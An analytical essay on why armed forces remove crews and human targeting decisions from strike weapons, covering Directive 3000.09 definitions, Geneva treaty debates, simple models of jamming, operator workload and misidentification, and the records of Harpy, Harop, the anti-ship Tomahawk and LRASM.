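# Why militaries remove humans from strike weapons: the operational incentives for autonomous aircraft and missiles

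## Taking the human out of the aircraft and out of the decision to fire

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, dates from the early 1990s. With most drones in today's wars, a person watches the video from the drone's camera, picks the target and steers, so the strike depends on the radio link between operator and drone. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

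Armed forces are taking crews out of strike aircraft and taking people out of the engagement decision, meaning the choice to attack a particular target at a particular time. Public debate tends to treat these changes as one, but an air force can make either without the other, and a good reason for removing the crew may not be a reason to let a machine choose what to hit.

### Where a person acts in the kill chain

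Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. One common version has six steps: find a possible target, fix it (establish what and where it is), track it (keep it in view), target it (decide to strike), engage it (strike), and assess the result. A machine may do some of these steps and a person the rest, so the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recommend specifying which of a weapon's functions are autonomous instead of calling the whole weapon autonomous. They worry much less about software that follows a tank a soldier has already identified than about software that finds the tank.

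With a crewed bomber, people make all the important decisions. Planners may have picked the target from photographs days earlier. The crew flies there, checks that the scene matches the photographs and releases the weapon. The crew can also call off the attack without radio contact.

A person on the ground controls a remotely piloted aircraft through a data link. People still decide whether to strike. A crew in a ground station studies the video, a commander approves the strike, and the pilot fires. But the video and the commands both travel over the link, and if it fails, nobody is aboard to take over.

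First-person-view (FPV) drones are small and cheap, and the pilot usually steers them into the target using the drone's camera. Despite the drones' size, Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a typical strike: a pilot for each drone, an operator watching sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. Some of these drones now carry terminal guidance, which is onboard steering for the last stretch of flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen and software holds the drone on it, even if jamming cuts off the video in the final seconds. Jamming is radio interference that cuts a weapon off from its operator or from satellite navigation. A person has still decided to engage, but may no longer be able to call off the strike.

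A homing missile widens the gap between decision and impact. The operator chooses a ship or vehicle before launch, and the missile steers itself to the target. Some seekers lock on before launch. Others switch on only near the target's expected position and home on what they find there, so the missile follows the operator's choice only if the right object, and no other, is in front of the seeker at that moment.

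A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Many models wait for an operator's approval before attacking, but those that search for a class of target, such as any transmitting radar, do not. The operator supplies an area, a time and a target description, and at launch nobody knows which radar the munition will hit, or whether it will hit one. The operator has decided that radars in that area may be attacked, but the munition's software selects the radar and triggers the attack.

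### An empty cockpit and a machine's choice

The bomber and the remotely piloted aircraft differ in where people sit, but hardly at all in who chooses the target. Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar signals, among the weapons that have met the usual definition of autonomy for decades. A pilot can fire one from an ordinary crewed fighter, so people can be in the aircraft even when, depending on how the crew has set the missile, nobody has picked the particular radar.

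An air force that takes pilots out of its aircraft to keep them alive may, however, gain a new reason to remove the human decision to fire as well. A pilot on board can choose a target in complete radio silence, but a pilot on the ground has to send that choice by radio, which an enemy can jam. Bondar and Mande call this link the tether and regard it as the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. It is harder to say how strong a reason this is, because terminal guidance can also get a drone through the last jammed stretch while leaving the choice of target with the pilot. Jamming is therefore a reason to automate that choice only if the weapon needs to choose a target without a link, rather than just reach one the pilot has already chosen.

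### Directive 3000.09 and the loop

Most analysts start from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, which the White House ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update. The directive covers both crewed and remotely operated armed platforms, and it classifies a weapon by who selects the target, regardless of whether anyone is on board.

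Under the directive's glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if, once someone switches it on, it can select and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find and track targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to them, as long as a person chooses the targets.

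Academic writers more often describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one is in a position to stop it. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" to operator-supervised. The match is loose because a weapon can count as semi-autonomous when a person chose the target but no one is still watching. A fire-and-forget missile qualifies even though nobody can stop it after launch. So does a missile that locks on after launch, as long as its users follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view.

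| Weapon | Anyone aboard? | Who picks the particular target | Class under Directive 3000.09 | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed bomber | Yes | Planners or crew | Semi-autonomous at most | In the loop |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | No | Ground crew or commander | Semi-autonomous at most | In the loop |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | No | Pilot or commander | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
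| Missile homing on a target chosen before launch | No, though the launching aircraft may have a crew | Operator, before launch | Semi-autonomous | In the loop, often with no way to recall the missile |
| Loitering munition searching for a class of target | No | The munition | Autonomous, or operator-supervised if someone can stop it | Out of the loop, or on it |

The qualifier "at most" is needed because the directive excludes unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand, including laser-guided ones. By the same logic, an FPV drone that a pilot flies by hand all the way into a truck is arguably excluded too, but adding terminal guidance brings it under the directive.

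The glossary's idea of a "specific target group" puts the loitering munition in a different class from the rest. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Tan shows how quickly this definition becomes hard to apply. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't specify whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one.

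A weapon's class determines who has to approve it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the Pentagon's special review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. It does require designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Tan, American diplomats said at the United Nations in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague.

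### Why analysts classify the same weapon differently

The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American defence company Anduril, fit three different labels in Tan's account. They can carry out a whole mission by themselves, so they are autonomous in ability. Anduril has marketed them with an "operator on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, so they are semi-autonomous in use.

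The directive's wording allows this confusion. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that its makers or users *intend* to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone that can attack alone, but whose owners mean it never to do so, fits both definitions. Tan concludes that the decision to let a weapon act alone matters as well as its ability to do so. That seems right for any single strike, but it awkwardly implies that an army could turn one kind of weapon into the other by changing a setting or an order, and an outsider examining the wreckage might see no difference. US commanders may not make such a change without specific approval.

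Other disputes concern how much a machine must be able to do to count as autonomous. British doctrine of 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the Ministry of Defence to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry's wish to say this shaped the definition, which it has since softened. They also find the American definition too broad to be much use on its own, because it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines (which the directive then excludes by name). Bondar and Mande want a still broader definition that counts targeting software as a weapon. They have a point, because if a program at headquarters picks the target and a drone only flies to it, inspecting the drone alone would miss the software that selects targets.

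Governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have also debated what counts as an autonomous weapon. Their expert group's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), treated a weapon as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person has set the target's parameters. This definition covers the Harpy. Delegates also disagreed over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (2025) recorded that some wanted to drop it because lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it. In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the draft definition workable and urged states not to narrow it.

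The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but they did not agree on what its words meant. Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that it takes the definition as descriptive and sees no bar to autonomous functions within mission limits that a person has authorised. On a generous reading, the search area of a Harpy is such a limit. In November a review conference of the convention declined to open treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument after Russia refused the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributed the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

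### The incentives, and the evidence for them

Armed forces have six main incentives to remove people from strike weapons. A weapon that can finish its attack alone may still hit when jamming has cut its link. Software can go from detection to attack faster than a person can check a screen and respond. One operator might run many weapons, whereas a single FPV drone strike now takes three to six people. An uncrewed aircraft has no crew to be killed, captured or rescued. Bondar and Mande note that after the United States lost an F-15E over Iran in April 2026, the operation to recover its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft. Weapons that need no seats or trained aircrew can be cheap enough to lose in large numbers. Finally, governments fear that a rival will field autonomous weapons first. Bondar and Mande share this concern and warn that Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons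 in combat.

Taking the crew out of the aircraft is enough to protect them and achieve much of the cost saving, even if a human still decides when to fire. Jamming, speed and staffing are the incentives to automate that decision. Fear of a rival can motivate either change.

The evidence on these incentives is uneven. Simple mathematical models show the effects of a given jamming rate or delay, but researchers have to assume those values. Service histories of homing missiles cover decades of real use, mostly against ships and radars, which are easier to distinguish from their surroundings than a truck in a village. Hit rates from Ukraine are more relevant, but they tend to come from military units, officials and manufacturers with something to promote, and sources differ on which launches they count.

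Investigations of single strikes give the most detail, but investigators can seldom tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Even basic facts about a weapon can be uncertain. Tan relays reports that Russia's V2U drone can select and attack targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

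Loss records give a fairly reliable count of dead crews and missing aircraft, but they can't be used to compare crewed and uncrewed aircraft directly, because commanders send uncrewed aircraft on missions they would never give a crew. Experimenters can hold conditions constant, but their volunteers know that nobody will die. Surveys record what people say they would approve of, and the answers can change with the wording. Official documents and budgets are the best evidence of what governments have ordered, but they are weaker evidence of motive, because the officials who write them are also arguing for funding.

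## What simple models say about jamming, delay, staffing and wrong targets

Simple arithmetic can show when an army gains by letting software choose the target, and how often the software would choose wrongly. The round numbers in these examples are invented unless a source is named.

### Jamming and the break-even point

An army could buy three versions of a small drone that searches for vehicles and can attack only once. With a hand-steered drone, a person picks the target and steers until impact. With a lock-on drone, a person picks the target and software flies the last stretch. With a self-targeting drone, software also picks the target, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

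An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the chance of a hit is the product of the steps' chances. Let D be the chance that the radio link lasts until the operator picks a target, q the chance that the operator picks a valid one, and g the chance that the drone then reaches whatever it is aiming at. The lock-on drone hits a valid target with probability D × q × g.

The hand-steered drone also needs the link to last from target selection to impact. If the chance of that is L, it hits with probability D × q × L × g. L can be low even without jamming, because a diving drone may drop too low for radio contact, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* points out. The self-targeting drone needs no link. If r is the chance that its software finds and selects a valid target, it hits with probability r × g.

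Both formulas include g, so it cancels out, and the self-targeting drone hits more often than the lock-on drone only if r is greater than D × q. Suppose the software finds a valid target 70 percent of the time (r = 0.7) and the operator picks correctly 95 percent of the time (q = 0.95). Under light jamming, with D at 0.9, D × q is 0.855 and the lock-on drone hits more often. Under heavy jamming, with D at 0.4, D × q falls to 0.38 and the self-targeting drone hits more often. The two are equal when D is about 0.74, so in this example self-targeting improves the hit rate only if the link fails before the operator picks a target on more than about 26 percent of flights.

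With g at 0.8 for all three versions, the chances of a hit are:

| Drone | Light jamming (D = 0.9, L = 0.9) | Heavy jamming (D = 0.4, L = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-steered | 62% | 15% |
| Lock-on | 68% | 30% |
| Self-targeting | 56% | 56% |

Lock-on software doubles the hit rate under heavy jamming while a person still chooses every target. The value of going further, to self-targeting, depends on where along the flight the link fails. If jammers are mostly around the targets and cut the link in the last few hundred metres, L is low but D is high, and lock-on software solves most of the problem. The case for self-targeting depends on jamming that begins before the operator has seen anything to pick, and on targets that nobody could have picked before launch. For a bridge or a parked aircraft at a known position, the operator can choose on the ground, so D is effectively 1 and the self-targeting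 drone does better only if its software picks targets better than a person does.

### Weapons and money per target

If p is the chance of a hit, and every hit destroys its target, an army needs 1/p weapons on average to destroy one target. Under heavy jamming, that comes to 6.6 hand-steered drones, 3.3 lock-on drones or 1.8 self-targeting ones. If each weapon costs c, destroying a target costs c/p on average.

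Price can change which drone is the best value. Suppose the hand-steered drone costs $500, the lock-on drone $600 and the self-targeting drone $1,000. Under light jamming, each destroyed target costs about $810, $880 and $1,790 respectively, so the hand-steered drone is the best value even though it misses more often than the lock-on drone. Under heavy jamming, the costs are about $3,290, $1,970 and $1,790, so the self-targeting drone is the best value by a small margin. It costs less per target than the lock-on drone only if the ratio of its price to the lock-on drone's is below r / (D × q), which is 1.84 under heavy jamming. At $1,200 the ratio would be 2, and the self-targeting drone would cost more per target.

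*Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that a long-range Shahed drone costs $35,000 and has about a 10 percent chance of reaching its target, which gives $350,000 per target struck. Russia's most cost-effective missile, probably the Kh-22, cost around $1 million per target struck, although about 95 percent of those missiles got through. So a drone can be cheaper per target struck than a missile even if nine in ten drones fail.

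The result is sensitive to both the drone's price and its hit rate. Published estimates of a Shahed's price ran from $20,000 to $80,000, and at the top of that range a struck target costs $800,000. The failures included an unknown number of decoys, which were never meant to hit anything. CSIS's *Russia’s Massed Strikes* reported that the hit rate later rose to nearly 20 percent, which would halve the cost per target. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found rates from 5 to 66 percent in different attacks.

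Counting struck targets is also a crude measure because it ignores how much payload each weapon delivers. The Kh-22 carries about 2,200 pounds and the Shahed about 110, so by CSIS's figures the missile delivers a pound of payload for roughly a seventh of what the Shahed costs per pound. The Shahed is the better buy against a target such as a transformer, but perhaps not against a bunker. Most of these drones flew to coordinates that planners had entered before launch, so their low cost has little to do with who chooses the target.

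### How far a target moves during a delay

The distance a target moves during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) gives a typical delay of 0.25 to 1 second each way for an aircraft that a pilot controls by satellite. The video reaches the pilot late and the pilot's command reaches the aircraft late, so the whole loop takes 0.5 to 2 seconds. In that time, a truck at 60 kilometres an hour moves 8 to 33 metres, a person on foot moves 3 metres at most, and a fighter at 450 knots moves about 120 to 460 metres. A drone on a direct radio link to a pilot a few kilometres away has a much shorter delay.

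Thirtyacre, a retired US Air Force colonel, measured the effect of delay on 29 fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator. Each flew 12 dogfights against a computer-controlled opponent, at six levels of delay and from two starting positions. Thirtyacre scored their positions from 1 (directly behind the opponent and pointing at it) to −1 (directly in front of it). In the high-speed fights, a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the average score by about 0.4. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also lost control of their airspeed. Many still ended up in a good position, but only because Thirtyacre had given them an aircraft that could turn harder than the opponent's. He argues that a loss of 0.4 would probably mean defeat if the aircraft were equal.

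Link delay is a strong reason to put the flying on board but a weaker reason to put the choice of target there, because once a pilot has designated an enemy aircraft or a truck, onboard software can pursue it without that delay.

A person's thinking time is much longer than the link delay. While an operator studies the video for 30 seconds, the truck can drive 500 metres, but this doesn't prevent the strike if the drone's camera can follow it. Thinking time prevents a strike only if the target drives out of reach, such as into a garage, or if an incoming missile hits before the operator decides.

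To account for this, the formula needs one more factor, w, the chance that the target is still available once the operator has decided. The lock-on drone then hits with probability D × q × w × g. If half the targets get away (w = 0.5), its hit rate under light jamming falls from 68 to 34 percent, well below the self-targeting drone's 56. The lock-on drone still hits more often as long as at least 82 percent of targets remain available. Most buildings, bridges and parked vehicles would meet that condition, but a missile launcher that fires and drives off might not.

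### How many drones one operator can run

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can manage "fan-out". *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) calculates it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore its performance. Fan-out is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the robot the person is attending to.

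A hand-steered drone needs constant attention during its attack, so its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is one. If a lock-on drone can search alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of an operator's attention to pick a target, one operator could run ten. A self-targeting drone picks its own target, so the operator spends time only on launching, rerouting and recovering it.

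Ten is an optimistic upper limit, because it assumes that the drones need attention one at a time, in perfect rotation, and that the operator works every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping the operator below that level would reduce the ten drones to seven. The paper also adds waiting time to the formula, because drones queue for attention and an operator may not notice that one needs help. Fan-out then becomes one plus the ratio of neglect time to the sum of interaction and waiting time. If each of the ten drones waits one minute on average, the result falls from 10 to 5.5.

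Cummings and Mitchell measured real waits by having 12 people, most of them officer trainees or serving officers, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. They compared four levels of automation, the highest of which put the human on the loop: the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds.

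Including waiting time in the model cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 to 67 percent, with the smallest reduction for the version with the veto. Operators did worst with software that recommended schedule changes, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people were tested at each level of automation, so the percentages are rough. But the main cause of delay was operators failing to notice that a drone needed attention, which faster software on the drone wouldn't fix.

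How many robots one person can handle also depends on trust. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator believes it can. An operator who underestimates that time checks on the robot too often, and one who overestimates it comes back too late. In their study, the two most common fan-out formulas both predicted more robots per person than people could handle.

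*FleetScape* (2026), a civilian study of a mixed-reality display for supervising inspection drones, estimated that each drone would need its pilot about once every 263 seconds, and that taking manual control would occupy the pilot for about 38 seconds. If every intervention required manual control, one pilot could keep up with about seven drones. The study tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

One person has directed far more than that by giving orders to groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a November 2021 exercise run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at a mock town on a US Army base. A commander in a virtual-reality headset gave orders, such as to surveil a building, and software assigned drones and ground robots to carry them out. The researchers estimated the commander's workload 12,181 times and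 found overload in 3.2 percent of those estimates.

The fan-out formula doesn't describe this arrangement well, because it assumes that each robot needs separate attention. But the exercise also left out the hardest part of a strike. Printed tags stood in for enemy fighters and civilians, and the robots read each tag's number and looked up what it meant. One person can evidently tell 100 robots where to go, but the exercise didn't test whether one person could judge what 100 robots had found.

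The Pentagon wants this kind of ratio in the field. In November 2026 it announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of drones, and an officer on the project promised that it would "cut operator workload", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The saving in people may be smaller than the ratio suggests, because the pilot is only one member of an FPV team and someone still has to arm each drone.

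### How many attacks hit the wrong thing

The chance r that the software finds a valid target depends on its recogniser, a program that checks each object in view and flags those it classifies as targets. Suppose the recogniser flags 90 percent of valid targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. If the drones look over 5,000 objects and 1 in 50 is a valid target, the recogniser flags 90 of the 100 valid targets and 98 of the 4,900 other objects. If the drones attack everything it flags, only 90 of 188 attacks, or about 48 percent, are against valid targets.

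Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. The 2 percent applies to a far larger group than the 90 percent does, so the wrong flags outnumber the right ones. The same recogniser does much better or worse in other surroundings:

| Setting | Valid targets among objects seen | Share of attacks that go against valid targets | Wrong objects attacked for every 100 valid targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea with few civilian ships | 1 in 2 | 98% | 2 |
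| Front line that civilians have left | 1 in 10 | 83% | 20 |
| Area with mixed traffic | 1 in 50 | 48% | 109 |
| City | 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 2,220 |

The proportions in the table are invented, but analysts agree on the direction. Inside Unmanned Systems notes that civilian warships and tanks are unlikely to turn up in a war zone, while errors multiply when the targets are people or light vehicles. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that limited lawful use was likely possible against military vehicles and in places without civilians, such as under the sea. The table's labels are approximate, though. A strait full of tankers and fishing boats may be closer to the mixed area than to the open sea, and a front line has burnt-out vehicles and friendly troops.

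Better software helps, but for 90 percent of attacks in the city to go against valid targets, with the same detection rate, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about 1 object in 10,000. Engineers can also make a given recogniser stricter, but it will then miss more valid targets. If a stricter setting missed 40 percent of valid targets and flagged 0.2 percent of other objects, the share of attacks in the mixed area that go against valid targets would rise from 48 to 86 percent. How strict to be depends on how bad a wrong attack is compared with a missed one, which the formula can't determine and commanders and governments have to judge.

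The base rate also changes the comparison between the drones. A single-use drone attacks the first thing its software flags, so r can't be higher than the share of flags that are correct. In the mixed area that share is 0.48, so the earlier value of 0.7 was too high. Under heavy jamming, 0.48 is still higher than the lock-on drone's 0.38. Out of 100 lock-on drones, about 30 hit valid targets and 2 hit something else. Out of 100 self-targeting drones, up to 38 hit valid targets and about 42 hit something else. An army that counts only destroyed targets would choose the self-targeting drone here, but one that also counts what else it destroys almost certainly would not. In the city, r is at most 0.04, and the self-targeting drone does worse by either measure.

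In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (2002), David Jacques of the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out a fuller version of this problem for munitions that search a wide area. Every false attack uses up the munition, so it can reach the real target only if it hasn't already attacked something else. If it would make α false attacks per square kilometre on average, and a single target lies at random somewhere in an area A, the chance of reaching the target is (1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA), where e is about 2.718.

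With an area of 50 square kilometres and an 80 percent chance of recognising the target on reaching it, r is 0.78 if the munition would make one false attack per 1,000 square kilometres, 0.63 at one per 100, and 0.16 at one per 10. At the last rate, the self-targeting drone hits less often than the lock-on drone does even under heavy jamming.

Jacques stresses that the false-attack rate depends on the place and the target as well as the software. The rate is much lower when a weapon is looking for a Scud missile launcher in a desert than when it is looking for a command van near a highway junction. A hit rate measured on a desert test range is therefore a poor guide to how the weapon will perform near a junction.

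A human check would prevent many of the wrong attacks, but how many depends on whether an attack goes ahead when the human does nothing. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), inaction stops the engagement if the operator is in the loop and allows it if the operator is on the loop.

Suppose an operator would approve 95 percent of the valid targets and 10 percent of the other objects among the 188 flags from the mixed area. If the operator reviews every flag, there are about 86 valid attacks and 10 wrong ones, whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop. If the operator is too busy, or the link too poor, to review more than half of the flags, the results differ. With the operator in the loop, unreviewed flags are not attacked, so there are about 43 valid attacks and 5 wrong ones. With the operator on the loop, unreviewed flags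 are all attacked, so there are about 88 valid attacks and 54 wrong ones. If the link is completely jammed, a weapon with a human in the loop makes no strikes, while one with a human on the loop attacks every flag unsupervised.

### Where the assumptions break down

The formulas assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the other steps and of what happens to the next drone, but jamming can stop every drone in an area at once. If five lock-on drones attack one target under heavy jamming, each with a 30 percent chance of hitting, and their outcomes are independent, at least one hits 84 percent of the time. But if D is 0.4 because a jammer covers the whole area on six days out of ten, all five fail together on those days, and the chance of any hit is about 40 percent. Sending more cheap drones therefore helps much less against such a jammer than against random failures. This counts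 in favour of self-targeting, which would still work on the jammed days.

Recognition errors also come in clusters, which counts against autonomous weapons. Jacques considers three kinds of harmless object, which a munition mistakes for targets 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time. The average is 10 percent in the mix he assumes. But if one munition has mistaken a particular object for a target, the chance that a second will do the same is 14.5 percent, because the object is probably of the kind most often mistaken. Munitions with identical software, approaching from the same direction, could make the same mistakes far more often than that.

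One safeguard is to have a second munition confirm the target before either attacks. In Jacques's calculations, confirmation raised the chance of success from 14 to 38 percent in one case with many false targets, but lowered it slightly, from 72 to 70 percent, where false targets were rare and the warheads powerful. He assumed that the two munitions' errors were independent. The more alike their errors are, the less confirmation helps. The same is true of a human check, since a blurred picture may lead the software and the operator to make the same mistake.

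Error rates can also change when snow, smoke, mud or a new kind of camouflage makes the real scene look different from the test data on which engineers measured them. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* described a demonstration video in which targeting software marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets. If the recogniser's rate of wrong flags rises from 2 to 4 percent, the share of attacks on valid targets in the mixed area drops from 48 to 31 percent. The operator's 95 percent would probably also fall with fatigue, a worse picture or a longer queue of flags.

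Finally, the formulas leave out an enemy who is trying to make the weapon fail. If the enemy adds 100 decoys to the 5,000 objects in the mixed area and the recogniser flags 90 of them, the drones make 278 attacks, 32 percent of them against valid targets. Decoys fool people too, so q falls along with r, and which falls further depends on the decoy. An operator might notice that a tank has left no tracks in the mud. A recogniser would check for tracks only if its designers had thought of them. Once the enemy learns what the recogniser misses, the same trick can work on every drone running that software until someone updates it.

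## The service record of missiles that find their own targets

Armed forces show their preferences more reliably by what they buy, alter, restrict and scrap than by what they announce, because each of those choices means spending money or giving up a capability. But a service may scrap a good weapon because its budget shrank, or buy one with an automatic mode and never use it. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, warn that they cannot tell whether armed forces use the automatic features that manufacturers advertise.

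### Radar hunters: Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Its only sensor is a radio receiver, which users set before launch to the frequencies of the radars they want to hit. The Harpy then dives onto a matching signal without human approval.

The Harpy's buyers wanted a weapon that could wait for a radar to switch on. A radar crew can defeat an ordinary anti-radar missile by switching off the radar, because such missiles can't stay in the air for long. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) estimates that the American HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so it is useful only against a particular radar that someone has already found. IAI says the Harpy can fly for nine hours. If the radar goes silent during the dive, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling.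 The crew must then either leave the radar off or risk attack, and both outcomes help an air force that wants to fly past. Asking an operator to approve each dive would also add little, because the Harpy's radio receiver produces no picture for the operator to check.

Watts and Bode list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of the Harpy besides Israel. Taiwan developed a very similar weapon, the Chien Hsiang, and planned to have 104 of them by 2025. Although the concept has spread, there is little public record of the Harpy's use in combat.

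IAI's next design, the Harop, has daylight and infrared cameras and a two-way data link. It flies itself to a holding area, where an operator studies the video, picks a target and can call off the attack. IAI designed it this way partly to hit targets that don't transmit, which a radio receiver can't find. Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in 2016, and an Armenian spokesman said that one struck such a target, a bus carrying military volunteers, and killed seven. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian air defences in 2020, and in May 2025 Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 that India had launched.

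The later Mini Harpy carries both kinds of sensor. According to reports that Watts and Bode cite, it can attack a transmitting radar by itself but needs an operator's guidance against anything it can find only by camera. IAI evidently thought customers would accept autonomy against radars but not against these other targets.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk and its successors

The US Navy put the anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. It could reach ships about 250 nautical miles away, far beyond the range of any sensor on the ship that launched it, so the crew fired it towards a ship that someone else had reported. Near the target's expected position, the missile weaved across the area, searching for enemy radar signals and using its own radar to lock on to a ship. It had no data link, so no one could correct it after launch.

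The Navy was uneasy about this before it bought the missile. *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, a 1981 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, noted that a Navy assessment of tests and exercises in 1978 had found the service's ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon seriously limited. Identifying ships was one of the weakest parts.

Much of the problem was the delay between the sighting of a ship and the missile's arrival. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog article that draws on the naval historian Norman Friedman, says the Navy eventually cut the time a sighting took to reach the launching ship from several hours to usually less than one. The missile then needed about half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles. If the sighting was an hour old at launch, a ship steaming at 30 knots could be anywhere within 45 nautical miles of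 its reported position by the time the missile arrived, and other ships might have moved into the area.

Naval Gazing describes a simulation from the 1980s in which the Navy's side fired 139 of these missiles. The Navy had wanted 90 percent to hit the intended ship, but only 17 missiles did. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and 61 hit nothing. About one in ten of the hits was on a neutral ship.

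The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s and converted the stock to attack targets on land. A 2016 U.S. Naval Institute history of the Tomahawk attributes the missile's short life to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships at such distances, and to how far a fast ship could move during the flight. There were other reasons to drop it. GAO had called the threat from Soviet surface ships relatively low in 1981, and by the early 1990s that threat had largely gone. Each missile also cost about $4.4 million, against $886,000 for the shorter-ranged Harpoon. Doubt about what the missile would find probably made it easier to give up, but nobody can say whether the Navy would have kept it if the Soviet Union had survived.

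The Navy returned to the idea once sensors and data links had improved. In 2009 it began work with DARPA on the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM, because it expected an enemy such as China to jam data links and satellite navigation. LRASM detects ships' radar signals and uses an infrared camera for the final approach. A person chooses the target ship before launch. The missile can receive updates in flight, but if the link fails, it is meant to avoid defences, find the chosen ship among others and select the point to hit on its own. In a 2013 test off California, the missile switched to its own guidance halfway and hit a moving target ship, with other ships in the area.

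The Pentagon treats LRASM as semi-autonomous because a person has picked the target. That label is fair if the missile reliably finds that ship. The old Tomahawk's crews had also picked a ship, but Scharre and Horowitz class it with weapons that select their own targets. The two missiles differ mostly in how well their sensors tell one ship from another, and most of the public evidence about LRASM's ability to do this comes from tests and the manufacturer.

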